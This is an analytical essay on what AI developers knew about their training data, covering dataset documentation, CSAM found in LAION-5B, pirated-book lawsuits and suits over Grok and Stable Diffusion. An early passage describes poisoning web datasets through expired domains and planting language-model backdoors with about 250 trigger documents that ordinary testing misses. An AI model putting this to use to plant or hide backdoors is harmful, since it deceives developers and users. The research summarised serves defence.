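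Researchers bought some expired web domains listed in ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have tampered with. They returned an error message to every visitor and did not alter anyone's data. To measure the possible effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, the model mislabelled a picture they had chosen in advance. They looked for signs of real attacks of this kind and found none.

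Checking each file's hash during the download prevents this kind of tampering. Carlini and colleagues supplied the code for these checks to the most popular download tool, and the makers of six of the ten datasets adopted them. But three large datasets that appeared after they first released their paper had no hashes. The makers of those three had much less excuse than LAION had in 2021, because the problem and an easy fix were public by then.

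Hashes don't help if the harmful document was there when the compiler first collected it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many such documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were too few.

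For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is about one document in a million, and a random sample of 100,000 documents would have a 9% chance of including one. Ordinary testing of the finished model would probably miss the backdoor too, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears in its input.

The danger may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. Quality filters could probably catch pages of gibberish, though they would have more trouble with a subtler backdoor. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training used on commercial models. A developer can foresee that somebody might plant documents in its corpus, and it can reasonably be expected to verify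 hashes where they exist and screen text for obvious junk. But it would be unfair to call a developer careless just for missing 250 well-disguised documents among hundreds of millions.

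## What dataset makers write down

A developer that uses someone else's dataset usually gets a written description with it, and can read that in an hour or two, before running any filter or audit. The description is also evidence of what the dataset's maker believed, or was willing to admit, when it published the data, and a developer that has read it can't claim to have had no warning.

LAION-5B had one of the fuller descriptions. In an appendix to their paper, Schuhmann and colleagues answered 59 questions about the dataset, seven of which were "Any other comments?" They admitted that it contained sexual, racist and abusive material, but did not mention CSAM in any of their answers. They also wrote that nobody should put a model trained on it "as is" into production.

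### What each format makes a compiler find out

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) sets out questions for dataset makers to answer in writing. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. The questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. The paper advises makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and to answer the ones about contents once they have the data. It advises against automating the process, because the main purpose is to make dataset makers think.

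Other formats demand different kinds of work:

- A *data statement*, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, covers where the text came from, why the compiler chose it, and who wrote and labelled it. Someone who scrapes the web can rarely find out who wrote the text.
- A *dataset nutrition label*, modelled on food packaging, includes statistics that software computes from the data, so the compiler has to analyse the contents at least that far.
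- A *data card*, as Google first used the term, is a lightweight datasheet. It takes less time, and the compiler has less to find out.
- *Croissant*, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a standard way of listing a dataset's files, columns and licence so that software can read them. A hosting site can generate much of this without anyone looking at the data.

Researchers have also tried to automate filling in the longer formats. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes using language models to extract datasheet-style information from existing documents. This saves work but can only recover what somebody has already written.

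The datasheet has no question about whether any of the contents are illegal to possess, partly because of lawyers. An early draft had a section on legal and ethical considerations, but product teams at two large technology companies tended to avoid it. Gebru and colleagues spread those questions through the other sections, and after advice from outside lawyers they removed the ones that asked directly about compliance with regulations. The closest remaining question is whether "export controls or other regulatory restrictions" apply to the dataset or to individual items in it. LAION answered "No," perhaps thinking only of exports, but a criminal ban on possessing an image is also a very strict restriction.

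Adding a question about known illegal files to datasheets would be easy. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about security, concluding that datasheets already cover enough to need only a few extra questions. A dataset maker could state which lists of known illegal files it had used, when it used them, and how many matches it found.

### Answers from the code and answers from the contents

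Dataset makers can answer many of the questions from their code and records, without looking at any images. The people who wrote LAION's collection software knew the source, the number of entries, the CLIP thresholds and the columns in the table, because the software determined them.

Even these answers can be wrong. LAION wrote in the datasheet that it filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, and it published the dataset in March 2022. But in 2024, when it announced the cleaned version, it wrote that it had assembled LAION-5B in summer 2022 from Common Crawl data up to September 2022, which is impossible because the dataset was already out. CommonPool's makers wrote in their datasheet, published with *DataComp* (2023), that they respected robots.txt by using Common Crawl and the img2dataset download tool. Hong and colleagues cite one of the tool's developers as saying that,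 for practical reasons, it doesn't check sites' current robots.txt files, though it obeys tags on individual images. Many sites tightened their robots.txt files after 2023, after CommonPool had already been built from older crawls.

Other questions require someone to inspect the contents, such as whether the dataset identifies people or contains confidential, offensive or sensitive material. LAION mostly answered these by reasoning from the data's source. On confidential data, it wrote that it had collected the links "with the assumption that any data found was intended to be shared freely". On sensitive data, it answered "Yes", because people might have put such material on websites that Common Crawl visited. CommonPool's makers reasoned that sensitive data was "highly likely" in a collection of 12.8 billion items. These answers are correct, but both groups could have written them before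 downloading any images, and an answer like that is not evidence that anyone inspected the data.

Some dataset makers have checked their text for personal information and reported what they found. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes ArmWeb, a corpus of news articles for training Armenian language models. Its makers removed the bylines, then scanned the text they were releasing and found 942 email addresses in 782 documents and strings resembling phone numbers in about 8,971 others. Most were contact details for newsrooms and institutions. The makers left them in and published the scan report with the corpus. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch corpus whose makers replaced personal information automatically, then read 100 documents to check the results. They found some harmless text replaced by mistake, but no personal information that the software had missed. With a sample that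 small, the software could still have missed something in as many as 3% of documents, or 300,000 in a corpus of 10 million. The makers acknowledge that some personal information may remain.

Neither the code nor the contents can show whether people agreed to have their data collected. LAION reasoned that Common Crawl follows each site's robots.txt file, "thus users consent to their sites being crawled", but added that people in the pictures might not have agreed to the upload. Whoever runs a website sets its robots.txt file. Anna's parents could use one to consent for their own blog, if they had heard of robots.txt, but a child whose school posts her photograph has no say in the school's file.

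### The same questions for each dataset

The table compares what dataset makers wrote about their datasets. The last column draws on ArmWeb, the GPT-NL corpus and FineWeb-2. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes FineWeb-2 as a collection of about 5 billion web documents in more than 1,000 languages.

| | LAION-400M (2021) | LAION-5B (2022) | Re-LAION-5B (2024) | CommonPool (2023) | Recent text corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
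| Source | Common Crawl, 2014–2021 | Common Crawl | LAION-5B, minus removed links | Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | FineWeb-2: 96 Common Crawl snapshots |
| Consent | Not discussed | Inferred from robots.txt | Users must consent to seeing explicit material | robots.txt; no notice to individuals | ArmWeb: crawler obeyed robots.txt |
| Personal data | Not discussed | Yes; people may be identifiable | Removed links reported by Human Rights Watch | "Highly likely" | FineWeb-2: names and phone numbers may remain |
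| Illegal or unlicensed content | Filtered with CLIP; no guarantee | Filtered with CLIP; images keep their copyright | Removed 2,236 links matching lists of suspected CSAM | Filtered for sexual content, not checked against lists | GPT-NL: only public-domain, CC0 and CC-BY online sources |
| Checks | 3,456 samples by hand | Safety classifier tested on 3,000 images | 16.2 million hashes | Detectors compared with commercial ones | GPT-NL: 100 documents read |
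| Known failures | Tagger missed 8 of 12 sexual images | Safety tags "not perfect" | Filters alone can't be relied on to stop CSAM | Face blurring can fail | ArmWeb: contact details remain |
| Advice on use | Research, not production | Research, not production | Research, not industry | Research, not products | ArmWeb: research |
| Licence | CC-BY 4.0 | CC-BY 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | CC-BY 4.0 | ArmWeb: ODC-BY for the compilation |
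| Removal | No route described | Web form or email | Promises to remove illegal content once known | LAION's web form | FineWeb-2: opt-out form |

LAION became more forthcoming between 2021 and 2024, but not steadily. Schuhmann's August 2021 announcement included the caveat about illegal content in Common Crawl and the results of the hand check. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), the short academic paper that followed, has only one line on the subject, about using CLIP embeddings "to filter out illegal contents". It omits the caveat and the hand check. A developer who read only the paper would have come away more confident than LAION was.

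The LAION-5B paper gives conflicting guidance on its safety tags, and a developer could quote whichever passage suited its purposes. In the main text, Schuhmann and colleagues warn users not to rely on the tags to create a "production-ready" subset. In an appendix, they write that the tags remove almost all the unsafe search results, "giving confidence" that a generative model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

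A developer also can't tell from the safety classifier's test results how many unsafe images it missed in LAION-5B. Beaumont reported 96% accuracy on a balanced set of 3,000 labelled images. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless images in LAION-5B, those errors alone would have come to about 227 million, more than the roughly 180 million images it flagged in total. Its errors on the full collection must therefore have followed a different pattern from its errors on the test set.

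Deleting a picture from a website removes less from LAION-5B than LAION's datasheet implies. LAION wrote that the picture is then "automatically removed from LAION-5B", because the dataset only has links. But the dataset keeps the picture's caption, so a caption like "Anna's sixth birthday" would still be there. People can also ask LAION to delete the whole row, which is more useful. LAION's *Questions, answered* says that if someone asks it to remove an original image, there is "nothing to remove", because LAION stores no images. That is true, but most people presumably want developers to stop downloading the picture, and deleting the link would help with that.

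### "Research only", under a licence for everyone

LAION wrote in the LAION-5B datasheet that it was "neither safe nor responsible" to put models trained on the uncurated dataset into production. CommonPool's makers called it "incredibly irresponsible" to build widely used products on their dataset. Both released their tables under CC-BY 4.0, which lets anyone use them commercially if they credit the source. LAION said this licence "poses no particular restriction".

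The licence covers only the table, since the compilers don't own the pictures. LAION could have chosen a licence that prohibits commercial use of the table, though it is uncertain how far anyone can restrict the use of a list of public links. When it released Re-LAION-5B, it again advised strongly against industrial use and again chose a licence that allows it, Apache 2.0. This time, however, it required people who want the data to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

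LAION also had good reason to expect commercial use. The same datasheet names Stability AI as a sponsor, and the paper presents Stable Diffusion as evidence that the dataset works. In the 2024 announcement, LAION acknowledged that companies often train models on open datasets. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, and some who posted questions on the project's page said they were downloading for a company. It isn't clear whether those companies were doing research or building products.

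A research-only notice is still evidence of what developers knew. If a company read the words "neither safe nor responsible" and trained a product on the data without checking it, the company would struggle to deny that it knew of a risk. The notice is a weaker defence for LAION, the compiler, because LAION could see that a sponsor was ignoring it. Calling the work research may help LAION more in copyright law, where it has so far won in Hamburg on the exception for scientific research.

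The 2024 announcement ends with a legal disclaimer that LAION is "not responsible for the content that can be accessed via the links", although earlier on the page LAION takes "full accountability" for the accuracy of its datasets. LAION also says in the disclaimer that its researchers "do not inspect the content of individual samples", but they had inspected at least the samples behind the links that Human Rights Watch sent. LAION probably meant that nobody there had opened illegal images, but it worded this as a general statement about the dataset, which in effect tells users that nobody has looked at the contents.

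### How much of the form people fill in

LAION and DataComp at least answered the questions. Most people who upload datasets to Hugging Face write much less in their dataset cards, the descriptions on each dataset's page. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in every section that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. This is fairly reassuring, since cards matter most for the datasets that people use. However, a good card could also attract downloads, so popularity may not be what leads people to write better cards.

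The sections that people leave blank are the ones that bear most on what a developer could know. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and measured how much of each section had full or partial content:

| Section | Share documented |
|---|---|
| Description | 68% |
| Structure | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
| How the makers created the dataset | 17% |
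| Considerations for using it | 9% |

Only 18% of the dataset cards identified who had produced the source data. Uploaders leave out anything they would have to investigate rather than copy from the files.

Dataset makers are often careless about licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets back to their original sources and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, with error rates above 50%. A developer that checks only the licence shown on a hosting site has therefore done very little to find out whether it may use the data. Some compilers avoid the problem by choosing their sources more narrowly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes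 a similar but smaller corpus of 294,369 Polish documents from before 1918, released with a review of the rights for each source and a list of everything the makers left out.

Companies that keep their training data private publish even less about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers run, scores large developers on how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some of the indicators. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

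A high score would not show that a company had checked its data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) quotes the index's definitions for several data indicators, which cover how a developer acquires data, its five largest public sources, and whether it trains on data from its own users. A developer gets the point for crawling if it discloses the crawler's name and whether and how it respects robots.txt, so a developer that names its crawler and admits to ignoring robots.txt could apparently still earn the point. Scorecards for datasheets can have the same limitation. LAION-5B would do well on the purpose item in the *AI Data Development* (2025) scorecard, which awards one point for a clearly stated purpose, zero for a vague one, and minus one if no purpose is stated.

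### Does writing it down create knowledge?

A datasheet is good evidence of what a dataset's makers knew about its contents in general. LAION wrote that its dataset was "known to have instances of sexually explicit, racist, abusive" content, which is direct evidence that LAION knew the dataset contained such material. It is not evidence that LAION knew which entries contained it, beyond what the safety scores indicated.

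Answering a datasheet's questions creates new knowledge only if it prompts somebody to run a check. ArmWeb's makers knew how many email addresses were in their corpus because they had counted them. CommonPool's makers wrote that face blurring could fail and backed this up with a test of the detector. Makers who answer from general experience of the internet learn nothing new. Gebru and colleagues recognised this, writing that datasheets are not meant to serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

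Assumptions can also pass from one datasheet to the next. LAION asked a University of Washington office whether its work needed an ethics review. The office said no, because the data was public and LAION was not intervening with the people shown. Conference reviewers later found no serious ethical issues. CommonPool's makers cited both findings in their own datasheet. They also said they had taken stricter safety measures than LAION, and admitted that their own dataset had had no formal ethics review. The university's answer was about whether its rules on human subjects applied to LAION's work, but CommonPool's makers used it as part of the case for a different and larger dataset.

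Developers can inherit privacy protections the same way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the makers of FineWeb, an English web corpus, masked email and public IP addresses before releasing it. *EngGPT2*'s developers took text in five languages from the later FineWeb-2, and their paper describes the same masking and warns that names and phone numbers may remain. A developer that reads this warning knows to search its own copy for them.

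Honest answers can also be risky for the people who write them. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk. A prosecutor could use a statement such as "we found 40 images that may be illegal and have not reviewed them" as evidence, so it is safer for a compiler to write something vague, such as "the internet contains many things". Lawyers advise against scanning for the same reason, which probably explains some of the vagueness in these documents.

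### Are open datasets punished for being open?

LAION's defenders can point out that its troubles, including the eight-month withdrawal of its dataset, began because outsiders could examine the data. Schuhmann and colleagues list three private collections of captioned images, and they wrote that most companies gather such data by the same crawling methods. The largest of the three, for Google's BASIC model, had 6.6 billion images, more than LAION-5B. If the methods were the same, those collections probably contained similar material, but no outsider could download them and count it, and nobody asked Google to withdraw its collection.

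Scrutiny gives developers a reason to disclose less. Taylor and colleagues suggest that increased scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may explain why Stability AI, which had named LAION as the source for early Stable Diffusion, described later training data so vaguely. Copyright lawsuits would be reason enough by themselves. LAION argues that open datasets are also safer, because anyone can inspect them and help to improve them. Its own history supports this, since Thiel, Birhane and Human Rights Watch all found things that LAION had missed, and LAION removed links as a result.

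But publishing a dataset also spreads whatever is in it. Everyone who downloaded LAION-5B in full was likely to receive illegal images, whereas a private collection with the same contents stays with one company. Hong and colleagues add that LAION's public search tool, meant to help people find their own pictures, could also help others gather information about them. People may also fail to inspect a public dataset. LAION-5B was public for almost 21 months before the Stanford report, and NudeNet for about six years before anyone reported the abuse images in it.

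A company that keeps its data private doesn't necessarily neglect it. Amazon scanned its training data for CSAM and removed what it found before training. LAION did not check its data against hash lists of known CSAM before publishing, and was criticised partly for that. Being open doesn't excuse the omission, because LAION could have asked child-protection organisations for their lists before release and still published everything it did.

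The complaint about unequal scrutiny is still right, and the fairer remedy is to expect more from closed developers. Some developers document data they don't share. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) says the model's developers are releasing a full list of sources and the amount of data from each, but only summary statistics for one commercially licensed source. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI allows this, while stricter proposals would require developers to be able to redistribute all their training data.

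Outsiders can use a list of sources to decide where to look, and laws now require some developers to publish a summary of this kind, but it doesn't include what the developer found when it looked. A closed developer could publish its findings too, without releasing any files, by stating which checks it ran, how many items each check flagged, and how many of those people confirmed. Amazon's letter to Senator Grassley contains most of those figures for CSAM, though Amazon provided them to a Senate investigation and not to the people who use its models.

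## What messages, complaints and court records show developers knew

Chat messages about a dataset tend to be franker than its published description because employees write them for colleagues. The messages also have dates, which makes them some of the best evidence of what people knew before a release.

Companies have admitted some of the claims in these records, in public statements or in messages they don't deny sending. Judges have found others to be true after reading the evidence. Plaintiffs have only alleged the rest. When American judges decide whether to dismiss a case early, they assume that the allegations are true, so a decision to let the case proceed doesn't establish what the defendant knew.

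### LAION's warnings

In 2021 a researcher on LAION's public Discord server asked how LAION handled illegal data that might be in its collection. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, answered that he guessed distributing a link to an image such as child pornography "can be deemed illegal". He wrote that LAION had tried to remove such things, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media reported the exchange in December 2023.

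Vencu's statement is an admission, but not of anything LAION was hiding, since Schuhmann's August 2021 announcement included a similar caveat. It also shows that a senior engineer had considered whether the links themselves might be illegal. LAION went on to publish a list fourteen times as long, still without comparing it with any list of known images. That is fair evidence of recklessness, but it falls short of willful blindness because Vencu described a possibility, not something he thought highly probable, and LAION had tried to filter the links out.

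A more specific warning came in August 2022. Someone told Hugging Face, where people could download LAION-5B, that one of the dataset's entries described "something related to pedophilia". In March 2023 one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Alex Champandard, who later tipped off the Stanford researchers, told 404 Media that the seven-month wait was "highly questionable".

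It isn't clear when anyone at LAION first saw the report, so the delay alone proves little. By the time the engineer replied, nobody could check what the picture had been. But the engineer could have searched the table for similar captions without opening any images, and Champandard's tip to Stanford began with a caption. LAION says it calculated hashes for its images in March 2023, the же month it dealt with this complaint, to stop attackers from slipping false samples into the dataset. For a proper check, it lacked only the lists to compare those hashes with. Failing to see that the hashes could be used this way looks like negligence, which is not enough for a crime that requires knowledge.

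After Champandard tweeted about the issue, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent much time and energy looking for CSAM and "none has been found". If she believed that, it is good evidence that Hugging Face didn't know, but she didn't explain how anyone had searched. The company told 404 Media that it scans what people upload, and that LAION-5B posed "additional challenges" because it contained web addresses instead of images. A scanner that examines only the uploaded files would pass a table of links even if every link led to an illegal picture. Hugging Face could therefore have honestly but mistakenly believed there was no problem because it relied on a check that could not have found one.

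LAION was less receptive to a complaint about copyright. In April 2023 the photographer Robert Kneschke, who later sued in Hamburg, asked LAION to exclude his pictures. It sent him an invoice for $979, saying that his copyright claim was unjustified. LAION may have been right about the law, since it has won in Hamburg so far. But complaints are the easiest way for the compiler of a dataset with billions of entries to learn about particular ones, and billing people who complain is likely to discourage others from doing so.

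LAION filtered its datasets before releasing them, and it withdrew them as soon as it learned of Stanford's findings, which it heard about from a journalist rather than from Stanford. This is a decent defence against the charge that LAION knew about particular illegal links and left them up, but not against the charge that it knew some had probably got through and did too little to find them. In 2024 LAION itself concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough and urged other dataset compilers to get hash lists from child-protection organisations, advice that any compiler relying only on filters today is ignoring.

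Other organizations in the chain mostly said that checking was somebody else's job or that they had done enough. In *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) quote Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, as saying it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took. Stability AI said it had trained on a filtered subset. It also said that a different company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version Stanford called the most popular for making explicit images. Skrenta's argument is reasonable for a general archive, but by the same argument Stability was responsible for checking the data it took from LAION.

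### Google kept its model back

Google trained the first version of Imagen, its image generator, partly on LAION-400M. According to O'Brien and Hadero, the company decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google later told 404 Media that it had used LAION-400M only for this first research model, and that no later version of Imagen used any LAION dataset.

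By its own account, Google knew what kinds of material LAION-400M contained and treated that as a reason to stop. Stability released Stable Diffusion the same year, after training it on a larger LAION dataset built from the same source. It could have learned much of what Google knew from the audit Birhane and colleagues had published in October 2021. Google was also freer to wait, because its business did not depend on an image generator, while Stable Diffusion was Stability's main product. That explains why the two companies behaved differently, but Stability could have found the audit just as easily.

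Google's decision to withhold the model from the public is a limited example of good conduct, because the company had already downloaded the pictures and trained on them. The laws on possession and copying apply to those earlier steps, so withholding the model would not have been a defence if the files were illegal. The reported findings also don't include CSAM, so they aren't evidence that Google knew about any.

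### What David Holz said nobody could know

David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, acknowledged in a September 2022 *Forbes* interview that the company had not sought consent from living artists or the owners of copyrighted work. He said there wasn't really a way to get "a hundred million images and know where they're coming from". He added that it would be nice if pictures carried information about their copyright owners, but that this was "not a thing".

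The first claim is partly right. Nobody can trace the owner of every picture on the web, because people copy photographs between sites and seldom credit the photographer. But Holz also said that Midjourney trained on published open datasets, and anyone using LAION's lists has each picture's web address, which is often a good clue to the owner.

The second claim is wrong. Photographers and agencies have embedded names and copyright notices in image files for decades, and CoreLogic's software had removed this same information in the case the two photographers lost. Plenty of pictures lack it, but a developer could still have used it to find many owners.

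Holz's remarks would help plaintiffs in a copyright case against Midjourney. He said that asking permission would be impractical, but didn't claim to think the pictures were free to use. He could still believe that training was fair use, but after that interview Midjourney would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect the pictures belonged to anyone.

### Books from pirate libraries

Library Genesis, or LibGen, is a site that exists to give away books without their publishers' permission. A developer that downloads its whole catalogue knows the source in advance, so it would find it much harder to dispute what it should have expected to find than a developer that crawls the web.

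In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic had knowingly downloaded pirated books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew had been assembled from unauthorised copies. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from LibGen, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded about two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. According to the ruling, the company wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, which suggests that it could have obtained books lawfully by paying for them.

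Alsup nonetheless ruled that it was fair use to train on books and to scan books Anthropic had bought, but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent company library. He left damages for a trial, including whether the infringement was willful. Willfulness was open to dispute because a company can know that a file is pirated without knowing that it is illegal to copy it for a particular purpose. Anthropic could argue that it had believed the whole project was fair use. But a jury can also find willfulness from reckless disregard, and jurors would have had little sympathy for a company that took seven million pirated books to save itself trouble.

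Anthropic settled before a jury heard the case. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books and to destroy the pirated files, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The maximum damages for willful infringement would have been around $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even if it thought it would probably win on willfulness. The settlement therefore doesn't show what a jury would have decided about Anthropic's state of mind.

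In messages that the plaintiffs filed as evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a Meta engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Torrenting is a way of sharing files in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it to others. According to an internal memo, the AI team had approval to use LibGen after an "escalation to MZ", the initials of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. So the people involved knew where the books came from, and some were uneasy about it, before they went ahead.

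Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, largely because the authors had brought too little evidence that it harmed the market for their work. He considered the downloads together with their purpose, while Alsup had treated building a library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria left open a claim that Meta, while torrenting books, had distributed them to other people.

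The two rulings show that the legal effect of a company's knowledge depends on whether it infringed. Both companies knew that their books came from pirates. For Anthropic, that knowledge could have multiplied the damages, because the judge thought keeping the copies was unlawful. For Meta, it made little difference to the training claim, because willfulness matters only if there is infringement. The evidence of Meta's knowledge could become important again if the distribution claim succeeds or if another author brings better evidence of market harm.

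The dispute with OpenAI is about why it deleted Books1 and Books2, two training datasets it had built that drew on LibGen. It deleted them in 2022, before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI told authors and publishers suing it in New York that it had deleted the data because it was no longer using it, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some from a chat channel called "excise-libgen". She held that OpenAI could not rely on its good faith while withholding the evidence that would test it. OpenAI said it would appeal.

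A deletion is ambiguous evidence, because a company may delete pirated books after its lawyers say using them is illegal, because it regrets using them and wants to stop, or because it needs the disk space. Even if legal advice was the reason, the deletion would show what OpenAI believed in 2022, not what it believed when it downloaded the books. The messages could show much more if people discussed the legal risk before the training, or talked about hiding the source. So far the court has ruled on who may read the messages, and has not found that OpenAI acted willfully.

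### The suits over Grok and Stable Diffusion

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in federal court in California in March 2026. They allege that its technology helped someone turn ordinary photographs of them into CSAM. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on their behalf, makes thirteen claims. The claims for producing, distributing and possessing CSAM depend on offences that require knowledge. The claims over Grok's design rest on negligence and strict liability, so the plaintiffs can pursue them even if their lawyers never find an incriminating message.

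The complaint is mostly about what Grok produces, but it also discusses training data. The plaintiffs say that filtering sexual and abusive content out of training sets is standard in the industry. They also quote xAI's announcement in December 2024 that it had trained its image model on "billions of examples from the internet". If they can prove that the filtering is standard, that would be useful evidence of negligence, because a jury can compare a company's precautions with its competitors'.

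In July 2026 two more plaintiffs joined, and the group added Stability AI as a defendant alongside xAI, which had by then merged with Elon Musk's rocket company and become SpaceXAI. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that Stability released Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that it had trained the model on CSAM. The dates will make this hard to prove, because Stability released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, sixteen months before anyone published a count of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. In their press release, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that Stability trained on "a dataset known to contain CSAM", a phrase that doesn't specify who knew or when.

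Some evidence predates the release. The High Court in London found that Stability knew its training sets came from LAION, and Stability's staff had been discussing watermarks in the pictures since June 2022, so they had paid some attention to the contents. By the release, LAION's public warning about illegal material was a year old. Somebody had reported the suspicious caption to Hugging Face that same August, though there is no sign that Stability saw the report. This evidence supports general knowledge of a risk much better than it supports the allegation that Stability knew.

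The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about what Stability did next. In November 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 to limit the model's ability to make CSAM, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Users complained, and one called the change censorship. The plaintiffs allege that Stability then dropped the restrictions from its later models to win those users back. Academic researchers found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual images than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. Those findings fit the allegation but don't prove Stability's motive.

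If the plaintiffs prove this, Stability could hardly argue that filtering was impractical or that it hadn't considered the risk, because it had already filtered one model for this reason. That would be good evidence that Stability was reckless about what its models could produce. But a company can decide to train on legal pornography, even recklessly, without knowing that the collection also contains real abuse images.

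Stability told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". This general denial doesn't address what the company knew about its data in 2022. SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

The claims against SpaceXAI include one clear example of item-level knowledge, though it concerns an output. The plaintiffs allege that a stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of an eleven-year-old girl. The company sent a single tip about her to NCMEC. The plaintiffs say the tip included the original photograph but not the generated images or the user's IP address, and that the company ignored investigators who asked for more. If that is true, someone or something at the company had identified at least one user's request as a likely crime, but this is not evidence of what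 was in Grok's training data.

### A survivor's claim about the training data

A separate suit directly concerns training data. On 26 August 2026 a woman whose abuser had filmed her as a small child sued xAI in San Jose, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. She alleges that the company trained Grok on images of her abuse, then trained it further on new abuse images that Grok had made. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* reports that the pictures have circulated since at least the early 2000s, and that police have submitted hundreds of thousands of files from the series to NCMEC. Hash lists should therefore include many of them, which would make them among the easiest abuse images for a scan to detect.

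But the complaint gives little detail about how the pictures got into Grok's training set. One argument is that xAI's terms treat whatever people post on X, Musk's social network, as training material, so Grok probably took in any CSAM posted there. That inference is reasonable for the collection as a whole but weaker for a particular woman's pictures. xAI may also have scanned the posts for CSAM before training on them, which only its records can confirm.

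The plaintiff also alleges that hash values belonging to her images have appeared in deepfakes made with Grok. A newly generated picture cannot have the same exact hash as the original, though a perceptual hash might still match if the two looked very similar. Even then, the most likely explanation could be that a user had uploaded the original and asked Grok to alter it. Although a match would be strong evidence that the user had the original, it would be much weaker evidence that xAI trained on it.

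She also alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok make abusive images and recycles them into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This would be easier to connect to xAI's knowledge than the first half of her claim. A developer that trains on its own model's output knows exactly where the images came from and can keep the prompts that produced them, so it couldn't blame a crawler, or a compiler like LAION, for their contents.

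Musk's public statements don't settle what xAI knew about its training data. In January 2026 he wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that over eleven days around the new year Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a sexualised image need not be a naked one and Musk was describing his own awareness. He was also referring to what Grok had generated, not what xAI had trained it on. xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the August suit.

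Judges have so far dealt mostly with procedure. A third proposed class action, filed in January, concerns Grok's sexual images of adults as well as of a child. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause that suit and move it to Texas, where users must sue under X's terms of service. A California judge has since denied both requests, apparently in the same case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling provides no evidence of what xAI knew.

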